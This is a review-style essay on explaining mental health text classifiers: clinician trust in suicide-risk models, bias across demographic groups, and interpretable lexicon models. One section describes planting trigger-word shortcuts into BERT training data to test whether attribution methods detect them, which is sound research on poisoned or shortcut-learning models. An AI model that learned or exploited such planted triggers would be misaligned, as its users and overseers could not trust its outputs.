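Few studies have tested explanations of a text classifier on mental health professionals. *Effect of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Trust of Mental Health Professionals* (de Oliveira, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) did so with Boamente, which uses a large language model to detect suicidal ideation in Brazilian Portuguese texts typed on smartphones. The professionals trusted the model too much without explanations, and explanations made them more critical of its predictions. Reports of the system's mistakes and the quality of the explanations also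 affected trust. Professional background, knowledge of computing and an educational session had no significant effect.

This is the opposite of what most of the imaging studies found, and it may be good news. But the study was exploratory and focused on trust, so it doesn't establish that explanations would improve decisions. Being more critical helps only if clinicians direct their criticism mainly at wrong predictions. In the example of 100 cases, clinicians who became equally suspicious of all advice and accepted 60% of it instead of 70% would make 56 correct decisions instead of 62.

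*The Clinician in the Loop*, a preprint, reports a survey of 33 mental health professionals. AI-generated data from several sources led them to change their recommendations when the data clearly pointed to a different diagnosis. The preprint attributes clinical errors to the data's low explainability. That is a strong causal claim for such a small survey, and testing it would require showing clinicians the same data with and without a good explanation.

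Psychiatrists also judge information by where they think it came from. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, 83 psychiatrists read notes about a hypothetical patient with depression, together with a summary and a treatment recommendation that were randomly labelled as the work of AI or of another psychiatrist. They rated the summaries less favourably when they believed AI had written them, whether or not the information was correct. Stated trust is therefore partly a response to the label "AI", and explaining a particular score may do little to change that.

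*Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) describes one of the largest deployments of an AI assistant for crisis counsellors. The counsellors reported greater efficiency and less mental strain, but also worried about relying on the assistant too much and losing their skills. The study covered their experience and did not test explanations. No trial yet seems to have given clinicians the same text-based risk scores with and without explanations and reported the clinicians' accuracy separately for right and wrong scores.

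### Why an explanation can raise or lower trust

An explanation can expose an error if it contains something a clinician can check. In the antidepressant study, one incorrect recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease, which makes the drug less suitable. If the explanation had listed "no heart problems" as a reason, a clinician could have spotted the mistake by looking at the patient's history.

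Errors in an explanation can help too. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) studied the reasons a language model gives for its answers, without assuming that they describe how it reached them. These reasons made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. But people relied less on incorrect answers when the reasons were inconsistent than when they were consistent or absent. A fluent, consistent explanation for a wrong rating is therefore likely to be the most dangerous kind.

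The same study found that giving sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers, whereas the 46 physicians were much worse at resisting incorrect advice when it had a citation. One possible reason is that a source helps people catch an error only if they read the source, and otherwise just makes the answer look well supported.

A detailed explanation can persuade people without showing that the model is right. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained many errors. Pendse and colleagues suggest that additional information may make people less watchful by making a model's output seem more valid. For the invented patient who gave away her dog, a model might write: "Low risk. Her sister rings every Sunday, and she has found the dog a good home." Both details come from her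 message, but this explanation makes a worrying message sound reassuring.

Whether a recommendation agrees with clinicians' own views also strongly influences their trust. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just Like I Thought*, found the same among police officers, and even well-explained recommendations did not overturn the officers' intuitive judgements.

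In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised clinicians' trust scores by about 18%. Trust was 57% higher when clinicians agreed with the AI's diagnosis than when they disagreed (7.55 vs. 4.80). Agreement was not randomised, so easier images may explain part of that difference.

If clinicians mainly trust advice they already agree with, false confirmations are especially hard to catch. The HIV clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* opens an explanation only after disagreeing with a prediction. Someone who does this would never see the explanation for a mistake they share with the model, even if it would have revealed the mistake.

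Too much explanation can have no effect because clinicians don't read it. In one study from the 2024 review, physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations that were complex, repetitive or slow to use. *A Pilot Study on Clinician-AI Collaboration in Diagnosing Depression from Speech* (Feng, 2024) found that more explanations increased clinicians' trust but also made the system more complex. A crisis counsellor handling several text conversations at once has even less time to read explanations.

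Clinicians can also lose trust in a model because its explanation looks wrong, even if the prediction is correct. In one study cited in the imaging review, trust decreased because the explanations located the relevant area poorly. With text, a clinician who sees SHAP highlight "hopeless" in "not hopeless" could reasonably think the model had missed the negation and reject a correct score.

Showing the model's confidence alongside its advice has similar problems. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested this with 28 health professionals working on breast cancer cases. High confidence scores increased trust but led to overreliance and less accurate diagnoses. With low scores, participants trusted and agreed with the model less and took longer to decide. In the melanoma study, by contrast, trust was practically the same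 for high-confidence and low-confidence predictions (6.95 and 6.96), so clinicians evidently don't always adjust their trust when a model's confidence is low.

### When trust should fall

A fall in trust is the right result when clinicians were trusting a model more than its accuracy justified, or when they become more suspicious of its wrong advice. In the example of 100 cases, suppose that better explanations reduce acceptance of right advice from 70% to 65%, and of wrong advice from 70% to 30%. Overall acceptance falls from 70% to 58%, and the clinicians would probably report less trust. But they would make 66 correct decisions (52 + 14) instead of 62, and catch 14 of the model's 20 errors instead of 6.

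That is still fewer correct decisions than the 71 that clinicians made when explanations simply raised acceptance to 85%. Which result is better depends on the cost of each mistake:

| | Acceptance rises to 85% | Clinicians become selective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice rejected | 12 | 28 |
| Wrong advice followed | 17 | 6 |

The selective clinicians do less harm overall if following one piece of wrong advice is more than about 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting one piece of right advice (16 ÷ 11 ≈ 1.45).

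A clinician who wrongly accepts a model's "low risk" advice misses someone in danger, while one who wrongly rejects it does an assessment that wasn't needed. Missing someone is usually far worse, so a service should welcome explanations that make clinicians harder to reassure. But a general fall in trust would be harmful when the advice is "high risk", because a clinician who doubts a correct flag could miss the patient. Studies that report one average trust score for a model can't distinguish these cases.

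The psychologists interviewed by Kelly and colleagues were willing to trust the model for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, provided that safety measures such as flags for suicide risk were in place. They also wanted to keep receiving data on its performance. Kelly and colleagues distinguish intrinsic trust, which comes from reasoning that makes sense to the user, from extrinsic trust, which comes from evidence of performance. Explanations mainly affect intrinsic trust. If an evaluation showed that a classifier often missed suicidal thoughts in teenagers' messages, clinicians should trust its low scores for teenagers less, even if its explanations sounded sensible.

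## Do explanations help people find bias and failures?

In experiments, explanations have mostly helped people confirm a fault they already suspected. A developer is far more likely than a clinician to notice that a classifier misses suicidal thoughts in teenagers' messages, because the developer can sort thousands of labelled messages by age and rerun the model on edited versions, while the clinician has only one patient's score and explanation. Some of the clearest evidence of bias in mental health text models comes from comparing groups of people, which requires no explanation method.

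A model can fail because it has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no sound connection with the risk, such as the name of a hospital ward. An explanation that highlights the ward's name would at least show readers the shortcut. A model can also fail because it never learned how some people express distress. If it gives no weight to the words that matter, the explanation won't highlight them.

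### Reading a crisis model's errors

Neural networks can learn accidental features of a dataset, and this concern shaped an early study of RoBERTa in crisis counselling. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk among text-based crisis counseling* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) used 5,992 text conversations from SafeUT, a service for people in Utah and neighbouring states. Counsellors at the service had given each conversation a risk level, and the researchers counted the 15% rated above "low" as higher risk. The model had an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 93%.

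Four reviewers read all 65 test conversations on which the model and the counsellor disagreed, but the team didn't use SHAP or any other attribution method to look for artefacts. The model had rated the risk lower than the counsellor in 32 of these conversations and higher in 33. The reviewers agreed with the model on 15 of the 32. For the other 33, the article contradicts itself. According to its table, the reviewers rated 13 as higher risk, as the model had, but according to its text, they rated only 40% as lower risk, which would mean they agreed with the model on about 20.

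Broadbent and colleagues suggest that the model learned real signs of risk in spite of inconsistent labels. This may be true, but the review can't establish it, because it left out the conversations on which the model and the counsellor agreed, about 530 of the roughly 600 in the test set. Rereading only the disagreements can reclassify a model's errors as correct answers, but it can't find errors among the answers already counted as correct. It will also probably miss shortcuts, because a shortcut that works on the test data gives correct answers.

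The counsellor's messages are one possible shortcut for the model, which read both sides of the conversation. The higher-risk category included every case that ended in an emergency referral. An alarmed counsellor might ask about plans or mention a mobile crisis team, so the model could have learned to detect the counsellor's alarm. Running it on the client's messages alone would help test this.

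The researchers also gave the model three conversations one message at a time and plotted how its risk estimate changed. The estimate jumped when a client wrote "I want to kill myself", and it also rose when a distressed client stopped replying. A client who stops replying may be in danger or may just have a flat battery. Three plots can suggest that silence leads to errors, but they are far too few to reveal a bias. The client had stopped replying in 14 of the 33 conversations the model rated too high and in 11 of the 32 it rated too low. Without the same figure for the conversations it rated correctly, we can't tell whether silence makes its estimates less accurate.

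The review did find a useful pattern in the 32 cases the model rated too low. In 20 of them, the client's problem was resolved by the end of the conversation, so a calm ending may lower the model's score. The researchers consider this partly appropriate. But the counsellors had instructions to rate the whole conversation, and a client who describes a plan early on may still have it when the conversation ends calmly.

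SafeUT had no demographic data to share, so the team couldn't check whether the model missed more people in some groups than in others.

### Sorting crisis chats by gender, wording and structure

A more recent study was able to compare men and women. It used chats from Sahar, an Israeli online crisis service. Sahar's counsellors had labelled about 17,000 of the chats as showing no suicide risk, general risk or imminent risk. The researchers trained a Hebrew transformer that processes each message and then the conversation as a whole, including who wrote what. They grouped the test chats by several characteristics and compared the model's results across the groups, but did not edit any chats.

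Their main measure besides AUC was F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to sensitivity than to precision (the positive predictive value):

F2 = 5 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (4 × precision + sensitivity)

F2 was higher for chats with more phrases from a list of suicide risk factors written by psychologists. The researchers concluded that the model relies more on explicit phrases when they are available. However, the AUC was slightly higher for chats with few of these phrases. Chats with many of them are also more often high-risk, and F2 tends to rise with the share of high-risk cases even if the model is no better at distinguishing those cases from the rest.

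A harder test left out every chat that contained an explicit term for suicide. The model did much worse on the remaining chats, with an F2 of about 53%. A version trained without the psychologists' list reached only about 35%. This is useful to know before deployment because a busy counsellor is most likely to overlook people who never mention suicide directly.

The number of times the conversation switched between speakers was weakly correlated with risk (0.105). The researchers suggest that counsellors ask more questions when they suspect danger. If so, the model could use the counsellor's suspicion as a shortcut, as it could at SafeUT.

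Gender was worth testing because Hebrew grammar often marks it. The model that only separated risk from no risk did about equally well for men and women. A second model, which separated imminent from general risk, had an F2 for imminent risk of 70% for men and 48% for women. The researchers treat this gap as a sign of bias. It may be, but a handful of chats could also have produced it, because the test set seems to have contained only 23 imminent-risk chats (the reported sensitivities, such as 39.13% and 60.87%, match 9 and 14 out of 23).

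An expert also read 70 chats that the model had misclassified. Errors on general risk often involved help-seekers who talked around the subject for a long time, and errors on imminent risk often involved short chats that the help-seeker had abruptly ended. Intake forms don't record whether someone talks around the subject, so sorting the chats by age or gender would not have found those help-seekers.

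### Planting a shortcut in a text classifier

The made-up-word test described earlier can show whether attributions reveal a shortcut. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted made-up words into copies of existing film reviews and Wikipedia comments and let those words determine the label. In the simplest version, one word was enough. In a harder version, the word counted only if another made-up word was also present. In another, the order of two words determined the label.

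The trained models followed the shortcut at least 99.7% of the time on texts that contained it, while models trained on the original data did no better than chance on the same texts. Learning the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would not have noticed the shortcut.

The researchers then checked how many of the planted words each attribution method ranked at the top. These are the results for BERT on short film reviews:

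| Method | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the gradient | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 98% | 88% | 77% |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 71% | 58% | 71% |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 79% | 27% | 14% |

The simplest method did best, although it shows only how much a word matters, not whether the word raised or lowered the score. That is acceptable for a developer looking for shortcuts but less useful to a clinician. On an older recurrent network, the method found only about half of the planted words in the two-word shortcuts. Changing the baseline for integrated gradients reduced its success on ordered pairs from 71% to 14%, so readers can't judge an integrated gradients result without knowing which baseline was used.

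In an example from Bastings and colleagues, different explanation methods gave the name "Eastwood" in one film review the highest, the lowest and a middling importance. A developer checking whether the model had learned to associate certain names with good reviews could have found support for either answer.

This experiment is outdated for generative models, but BERT and similar models are still common in mental health research. The comparison also leaves out SHAP. The 2026 deletion tests described earlier, on Reddit posts and dementia transcripts, gave mixed results for integrated gradients as well.

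A developer who sees a nonsense word at the top of an explanation's word list knows that something is wrong. In crisis chats, the shortcut might be "team" or a counsellor's first name, and the developer would have to realise that the word shouldn't matter. A realistic comparison comes from film reviews, where classifiers have learned to look for ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review. A depression classifier could do the same with a questionnaire total copied into a clinical note. The highlighted total would look like a sensible reason, but the classifier would fail on notes without one.

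### When nobody suspects the shortcut

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied people who didn't know what to look for. The study used images, not text. Its models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays and recognised dog breeds. In some training sets, all the images in one category had a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

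They checked whether a model had learned the shortcut by adding it to images that the model had placed in other categories. A model counted as faulty if it switched to the linked category more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time. This test requires no explanation method, and a developer could easily adapt it for text.

Attribution maps usually highlighted a visible tag when the faulty model processed an image containing one, but they often highlighted the tag for sound models too. On dog breeds, the maps from integrated gradients matched the position of the tag with a similarity of 0.79 for the faulty model and 0.77 for the sound one, where 1 is a perfect match. A person who saw only the second map would have wrongly concluded that the sound model used a shortcut. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background. In text, the counterpart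 of blur might be message length, spelling or tone, which no single highlighted word can represent.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier. They warned some of the participants that the model might rely on a shortcut. The table shows the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

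| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that no method worked without a warning, because a rating of 3 isn't a rejection. That seems slightly harsh, since attribution maps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. But a hospital needs more than a shift from "probably" to "unsure". The only group whose median rating fell below 3 had received a warning and seen concept scores. These scores measure how much a concept, such as "striped pattern", affects the output, so someone has to think of the concept first.

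A follow-up, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposed a different way to compare explanation methods and presented a more optimistic view of whether some of them can reveal unknown shortcuts. The disagreement is partly about how to measure success. A clinical service needs its own staff to notice the problem, and studies using dog breeds and X-rays can't establish whether they would do so with text.

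### A failure found by comparing groups

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, used a much simpler method to find a serious failure. They recruited 868 US Facebook users, half Black and half White, with similar ages and genders in each half. The participants completed a depression questionnaire and shared their posts. The researchers trained separate models on each group's posts and tested each model on both groups. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual depression scores.

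| Model input | Trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words and topics | White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Words and topics | Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| BERT embeddings | White participants | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| BERT embeddings | Black participants | 0.16 | 0.06 |

With 434 people in each group, the difference between 0.39 and 0.13 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Training on Black participants' posts didn't help, so the usual remedy of adding more people from the neglected group might not be enough, at least in a dataset of this size.

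A topic chart for the whole sample would have hidden a difference between Black and White participants. Rai and colleagues found 23 topics about negative emotions that were associated with higher depression scores overall. For five of them, including worthlessness, self-criticism and despair, the association held for White participants but not for Black participants, who made up half of the sample. Despair is among the first three topics the researchers list for the whole sample. A clinician who saw it on the chart would have had no reason to suspect that the association didn't hold for Black participants.

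A plot that places the word "I" at the depressed end matches established findings, but a model that relies on "I" could still fail for many patients. *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, a review of reviews, calls frequent use of first-person words the most consistent finding about language in mood disorders. In the Facebook study, more severely depressed White participants used "I", "me" and "my" more often, but Black participants' use of these words didn't vary with depression. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* also found no significant link in Korean patients, though its researchers point out that Korean speakers often leave pronouns out and that all the patients had bipolar disorder.

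Comparing groups reveals a gap but doesn't explain it. Rai told Penn Today that the models may need more data from Black people, or that Black people may not show signs of depression on social media. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects that Facebook posts are public and that people who face prejudice have good reason to discuss mental illness in more private settings. The objection is fair, and it makes it uncertain whether the result applies to crisis chats and answers to a clinician's questions. A service would have to repeat the comparison on its own texts, with suicide risk instead of depression as the outcome.

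### How an average and a word plot can both look fine

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 85% for nine tenths of the patients who will harm themselves and 50% for the other tenth. Its overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 50% = 81.5%, which most papers would report as a good result.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients who will harm themselves | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
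| Flagged | 765 | 50 | 815 |
| Missed | 135 | 50 | 185 |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 50% | 81.5% |

The smaller group makes up 10% of the patients who will harm themselves, but 27% of those the model misses.

A word projection of everyone's texts might not show this. Suppose "worthless" scores 0.40 in a plot of the larger group's texts and 0 in a plot of the smaller group's. If the smaller group wrote a tenth of the words at both the low and the high end, the combined score would be 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.36 (leaving out the centring step), which would still put "worthless" clearly on the high-risk side.

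People in the smaller group might describe distress physically and write that they feel "heavy". If that word scored 0.40 in their plot and 0 in the larger group's, its combined score would be only 0.04, close to the middle, where readers would probably ignore it. Separate plots for the two groups would reveal the difference in vocabulary. They wouldn't show that the classifier misses half of the smaller group, because the software draws the plots without using the classifier.

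Calculating sensitivity for each group does show the gap if there are enough cases. With 100 patients in the smaller group who harmed themselves, an observed sensitivity of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60%. With only 10 such patients, the interval is about 24% to 76%. Many studies of suicide risk have too few events to rule out a large gap for a minority group, so a report that they "found no bias" means little without the numbers.

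The comparison also assumes that the labels are right. If counsellors underestimate the risk of people from one group, a model that copies the counsellors will seem equally accurate for everyone. Testing the model against hospital records of later self-harm avoids most of this problem, although those records miss people who never go to hospital.

### What clinicians did when the model was biased

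Clinicians would find it very hard to notice such a gap from their own patients. If 2% of patients in both groups harm themselves in a year, the model in the example misses one person per 100 patients in the smaller group and one per 333 in the larger group. Few clinicians see enough patients to detect that difference, and they may never learn what happened to the patients they discharged.

People have a better chance of noticing bias or failures when the explanation gives an irrelevant reason. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, published in JAMA in December 2023. The Hospitalist reports that 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without them. Each clinician received nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory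 results and chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that six of the cases came with an AI prediction.

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports how clinicians' accuracy changed when they saw predictions from a standard model and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Compared with having no AI, the standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not reverse the drop. With fewer than 250 clinicians in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit from explanations, but it would probably have detected one that restored most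 of the lost accuracy.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians could see this evidence of the problem, but it didn't protect them from the wrong advice.

The study used image explanations and a medical emergency, so its figures don't apply directly to text classifiers or mental health professionals. A highlighted word is easier to read than a coloured patch on an X-ray, which could help clinicians notice an odd reason, but clinicians can also find a psychological meaning in almost any word. If the software highlights "Sundays" in the message from the invented patient whose sister rings on Sundays, a clinician might think that weekends are lonely for her. The model might have learned the word only because the service's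 weekend staff gave higher ratings. Low bone density is much harder to connect to pneumonia, and even that did not make enough clinicians suspicious.

The biased models in the study gave weight to something irrelevant. Bias is harder to detect when a model ignores how some patients express distress, because the explanation for a low score would highlight only a few ordinary words. To notice what isn't highlighted, the clinician would have to read the whole message and form an opinion first.

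### What each method can find

Developers can use explanations together with other checks, and each tends to miss different faults.

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attributions across many cases | Words with a surprising influence on the score | Tone, length and signals the model ignores |
| Word plots and topics | Odd links in the data, such as a ward's name | Whether the classifier uses those links |
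| Comparison of groups | Unequal accuracy | The cause, and groups that nobody recorded |
| Altered inputs | Whether a suspected detail changes the score | Details that nobody suspects |
| Reading errors | Unexpected patterns and wrong labels | Shortcuts that give the right answer |

Altering the input gives the most direct evidence about a suspected shortcut. Suppose a developer adds "Cedar Ward" to 200 low-scoring notes and the classifier then rates 120 of them high-risk, while adding "Maple Ward" changes only 6. The name "Cedar Ward" clearly affects the score. This test doesn't require an attribution method, although one may have drawn the developer's attention to the ward.

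The same kind of test could miss the failure that Rai and colleagues found, which is that the same words are linked to depression in one group but not in the other. Replacing "White" with "Black" in a post might not change the predicted depression score, so the model would pass. Even perfectly faithful attributions wouldn't show the failure, because they describe how the model uses a word, not whether the word is linked to depression in both groups.

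For the classifier that misses suicidal thoughts in teenagers' messages, a developer would therefore do best to start by calculating sensitivity for each age group. Someone should then read the missed messages from teenagers and a sample of those the model got right, since the SafeUT review showed the weakness of reading only errors. Averaging each word's attribution over thousands of messages can reveal possible causes that the readers overlooked. Perhaps the model gives low scores to messages with jokes or slang. The developer could test the effect of slang by rewriting a few hundred messages without it, then use new messages from teenagers to check whether retraining had fixed the problem.

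Clinicians can help by reporting explanations that look odd, even if they can't tell whether anything is wrong. For example, a clinician who sees "Sundays" highlighted can't tell whether the model is using the word as a shortcut, but the developer can find out by changing the day in a few hundred messages and rerunning the model.

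## Should clinical use depend on explanations?

Before using a text classifier, a hospital could require an explanation with every score, proof that the scores are accurate, or a model simple enough for staff to check by hand. Each requirement has defenders, who disagree mainly about what protects a patient when the model is wrong.

### The case for requiring explanations

If a psychiatrist keeps the invented patient in hospital because a model scored her message 0.71, the patient will want to know why, and the score alone gives her nothing to dispute. If the model relied on an overdose entered in her notes by mistake, an explanation would let her point out the error. The psychiatrist may also have to defend the decision to a tribunal or a coroner. The patient can hardly consent to having her messages screened without some idea of what the software does with them.

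These are good reasons to explain the decision, but the explanation doesn't have to come from the model. Attributions and written rationales are often unfaithful, so a patient who disputes one may be disputing something that never affected her score. The psychiatrist can instead read the message, talk to the patient and record reasons that the patient can challenge.

That reply works only if a clinician makes a separate judgement. A service that automatically acts on every score above 0.7 has no reasons to give besides the score. Neither does a crisis line that uses scores to order its queue, because nobody has yet read the messages at the back. The demand for an explanation from the model is strongest in these cases.

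### The case for validation

Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors often rely on treatments they can't explain. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades, for example, although nobody is certain how it stabilises mood. On this view, doctors should ask for good evidence that a model works and not insist on knowing how.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, add that explanations of individual outputs can give false reassurance. A heat map shows which part of an image mattered to a model, but not whether the model used it sensibly, and people tend to assume that it did. They recommend thorough validation and would keep explanation methods mainly for developers looking for faults. The trial in which explanations failed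 to protect clinicians from deliberately biased models supports their argument.

The comparison with lithium sets a high standard, though. Trials of lithium measured what happened to patients, whereas most studies of text classifiers measure agreement with a rater. Lithium also stays the same, while a model's accuracy can change after an update or when teenagers start using new slang. Anyone who applied London's argument strictly would probably reject nearly every suicide risk classifier published so far.

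Validation can also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (Shelat, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in the Reddit competition that requires a risk level, supporting phrases and 24 suicide-related factors. Two new ways of choosing cut-offs looked better in the team's own tests but lowered the entry's overall score by 0.026 and 0.029 on posts with hidden labels. Choosing the cut-offs on the same posts used for scoring inflated the result for the 24 factors by 0.068. Explaining the model's output for a single post wouldn't have revealed either problem. A hospital should therefore want someone other than the developer to test the model on new patients.

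Validation is a better guide than explanations to whether a score should influence care. But it does little to help the people a validated model flags wrongly, who can far outnumber those it flags correctly. People flagged wrongly may need a way to get a decision changed.

### The case for models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues for using models that people can follow directly, instead of explaining black boxes or merely testing them. She reasons that an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it, so any explanation that can't replace it must be wrong some of the time, and users can't tell when.

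Rudin also disputes that this means giving up accuracy. In her best-known example, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts. Her claim is most convincing for data that already come in meaningful columns. Shelat and colleagues cite a review of 71 clinical prediction studies on such data, in which machine learning did no better than logistic regression.

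A patient's message has no such columns, so somebody has to create them. The Suicide Risk Lexicon, which *Using large language models to create lexicons for interpretable text models* (2025) introduced, does this with lists of phrases. GPT-4 Turbo drafted the lists for 49 known risk factors, and clinical experts checked them. Software counts the phrases for each factor and divides by the length of the text. A logistic regression can then calculate

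log-odds of high risk = b + w₁ × (count₁ ÷ words) + … + w₄₉ × (count₄₉ ÷ words)

The invented patient's message has 37 words. Suppose the lists include "not sleeping" and "better off without me", but not her wording, "better without me". The value for sleep problems is then 1 ÷ 37, or 0.027, and every other value is zero. A clinician who has read the message can see that the model missed what she wrote about her family. A transformer would be more likely to recognise the paraphrase, but if it didn't, the clinician would have no such clear sign of the error.

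### How much accuracy a word list gives up

The abstract of the 2025 preprint of *Using large language models to create lexicons for interpretable text models* reports that the lexicon outperformed LIWC, a widely used general word list, and performed similarly to "deep learning models". Another version reports that it performed similarly to "some" deep learning models, and recommends large language models for text classification where people can use them.

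In *Text Psychometrics*, Low, Mair and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify the subject of a crisis conversation, such as suicide or bullying, or the forum a Reddit post came from. The table shows the average AUC across subjects.

| Model | Labelled examples per subject | Crisis conversations | Reddit posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 4,000 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
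| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 100 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| LIWC | 4,000 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 7B | None | 0.82 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | None | Not tested | 0.91 |

The lexicon's result is impressive for a method that only counts phrases, but the comparison favours it. It had 4,000 labelled examples per subject, while the language models had none. When the researchers' software couldn't read a language model's reply, which happened roughly 3% of the time, they gave it a random score. GPT-4o is also an old model, and recognising a subject is easier than judging risk.

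The comparison leaves out the most obvious alternative, a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the same 4,000 examples. Low and colleagues say that fine-tuned models tend to outperform lexicons because they take context into account. Broadbent and colleagues found that their neural model missed fewer higher-risk crisis conversations than a simpler model based on weighted word counts. Transformers probably still have some advantage over this lexicon, but nobody seems to have measured it fairly.

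### Building clinical knowledge into a transformer

Shelat and colleagues instead used clinical definitions to guide transformers. They tested 31 standard techniques on 1,635 posts by 153 people, and only five gave reliable gains. The largest gain came from showing the model the written definition of each factor and asking whether the post matched it. This raised macro F1 from 0.38 to 0.62 with the same model and training data. A much larger general model, prompted without training, reached only 0.40.

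Clinical knowledge made this system more accurate, but didn't make it easy to interpret. The final version predicts the factors with 11 components, each an average of five trained models. Seven more models find the supporting phrases, and a model with 72 billion parameters handles one of the risk levels. The system came third out of 53 teams, with a weighted F1 of 0.82 for risk.

The system's output could easily mislead a clinician, because the risk level, phrases from the post and list of factors such as hopelessness together look like a chain of reasoning. But the system predicts the factors separately from the risk level, so "hopelessness" isn't the reason for the level. It also uses its risk prediction when choosing the phrases, so they are partly a justification for a level it has already predicted.

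The team tried something closer to Rudin's proposal, a concept bottleneck, which first predicts named clinical concepts and then calculates the risk from them. Their model scored 0.736, and 0.740 with every concept set to zero, so the concepts contributed nothing measurable. However, the design also let information pass directly from the text to the risk level. The comparison most relevant to Rudin's argument would use a bottleneck without that bypass, and we still don't know how well one would do.

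### A readable model can still be wrong

Shelat and colleagues added hand-written rules, which anyone could read, to their system. One rule, meant to detect a completed act, was right only 28% of the time when its trigger phrase appeared anywhere in a post. Its precision rose to 67% when the team applied it only to passages that the transformers had marked as evidence, so the rule's accuracy depended on models whose workings people can't read.

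Word lists have a similar weakness with jokes. *In their own words*, a study of teenagers' smartphone messages before hospital admission, acknowledges that its lexicon can't distinguish active intent from jokes or hyperbole. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, people read all 8,247 flagged entries from one group of teenagers to make that distinction.

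Expert approval of a word list doesn't show that the model is valid. In *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, two experts agreed well when sorting sentences into the lexicon's categories (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) and rated the relevance of its phrases 4.14 out of 5. This is good evidence that the phrases fit their categories, but not that the categories predict what patients will do.

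The label a model is trained to predict matters just as much. *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection* defines suicide risk as an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts during the chat. An interpretable model could predict that label very well without giving any information about later suicide attempts.

Low and colleagues propose a useful check called a content validity test, which gives a model phrases that clinicians consider typical of a problem and counts how many it detects. A classifier for eating disorders could have a high AUC and still miss "anorexia" if the word was rare in the test data. One of their methods had an AUC of 0.82 on crisis conversations but detected only 51% of the typical phrases.

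The Suicide Risk Lexicon detected 99% of the test phrases, as expected, because the phrases came from the lexicon. The test also doesn't count false alarms, so a model that flagged everything would get a perfect score. This may be why the small Gemma 2B model detected 92% of the phrases even though its AUC was only 0.61.

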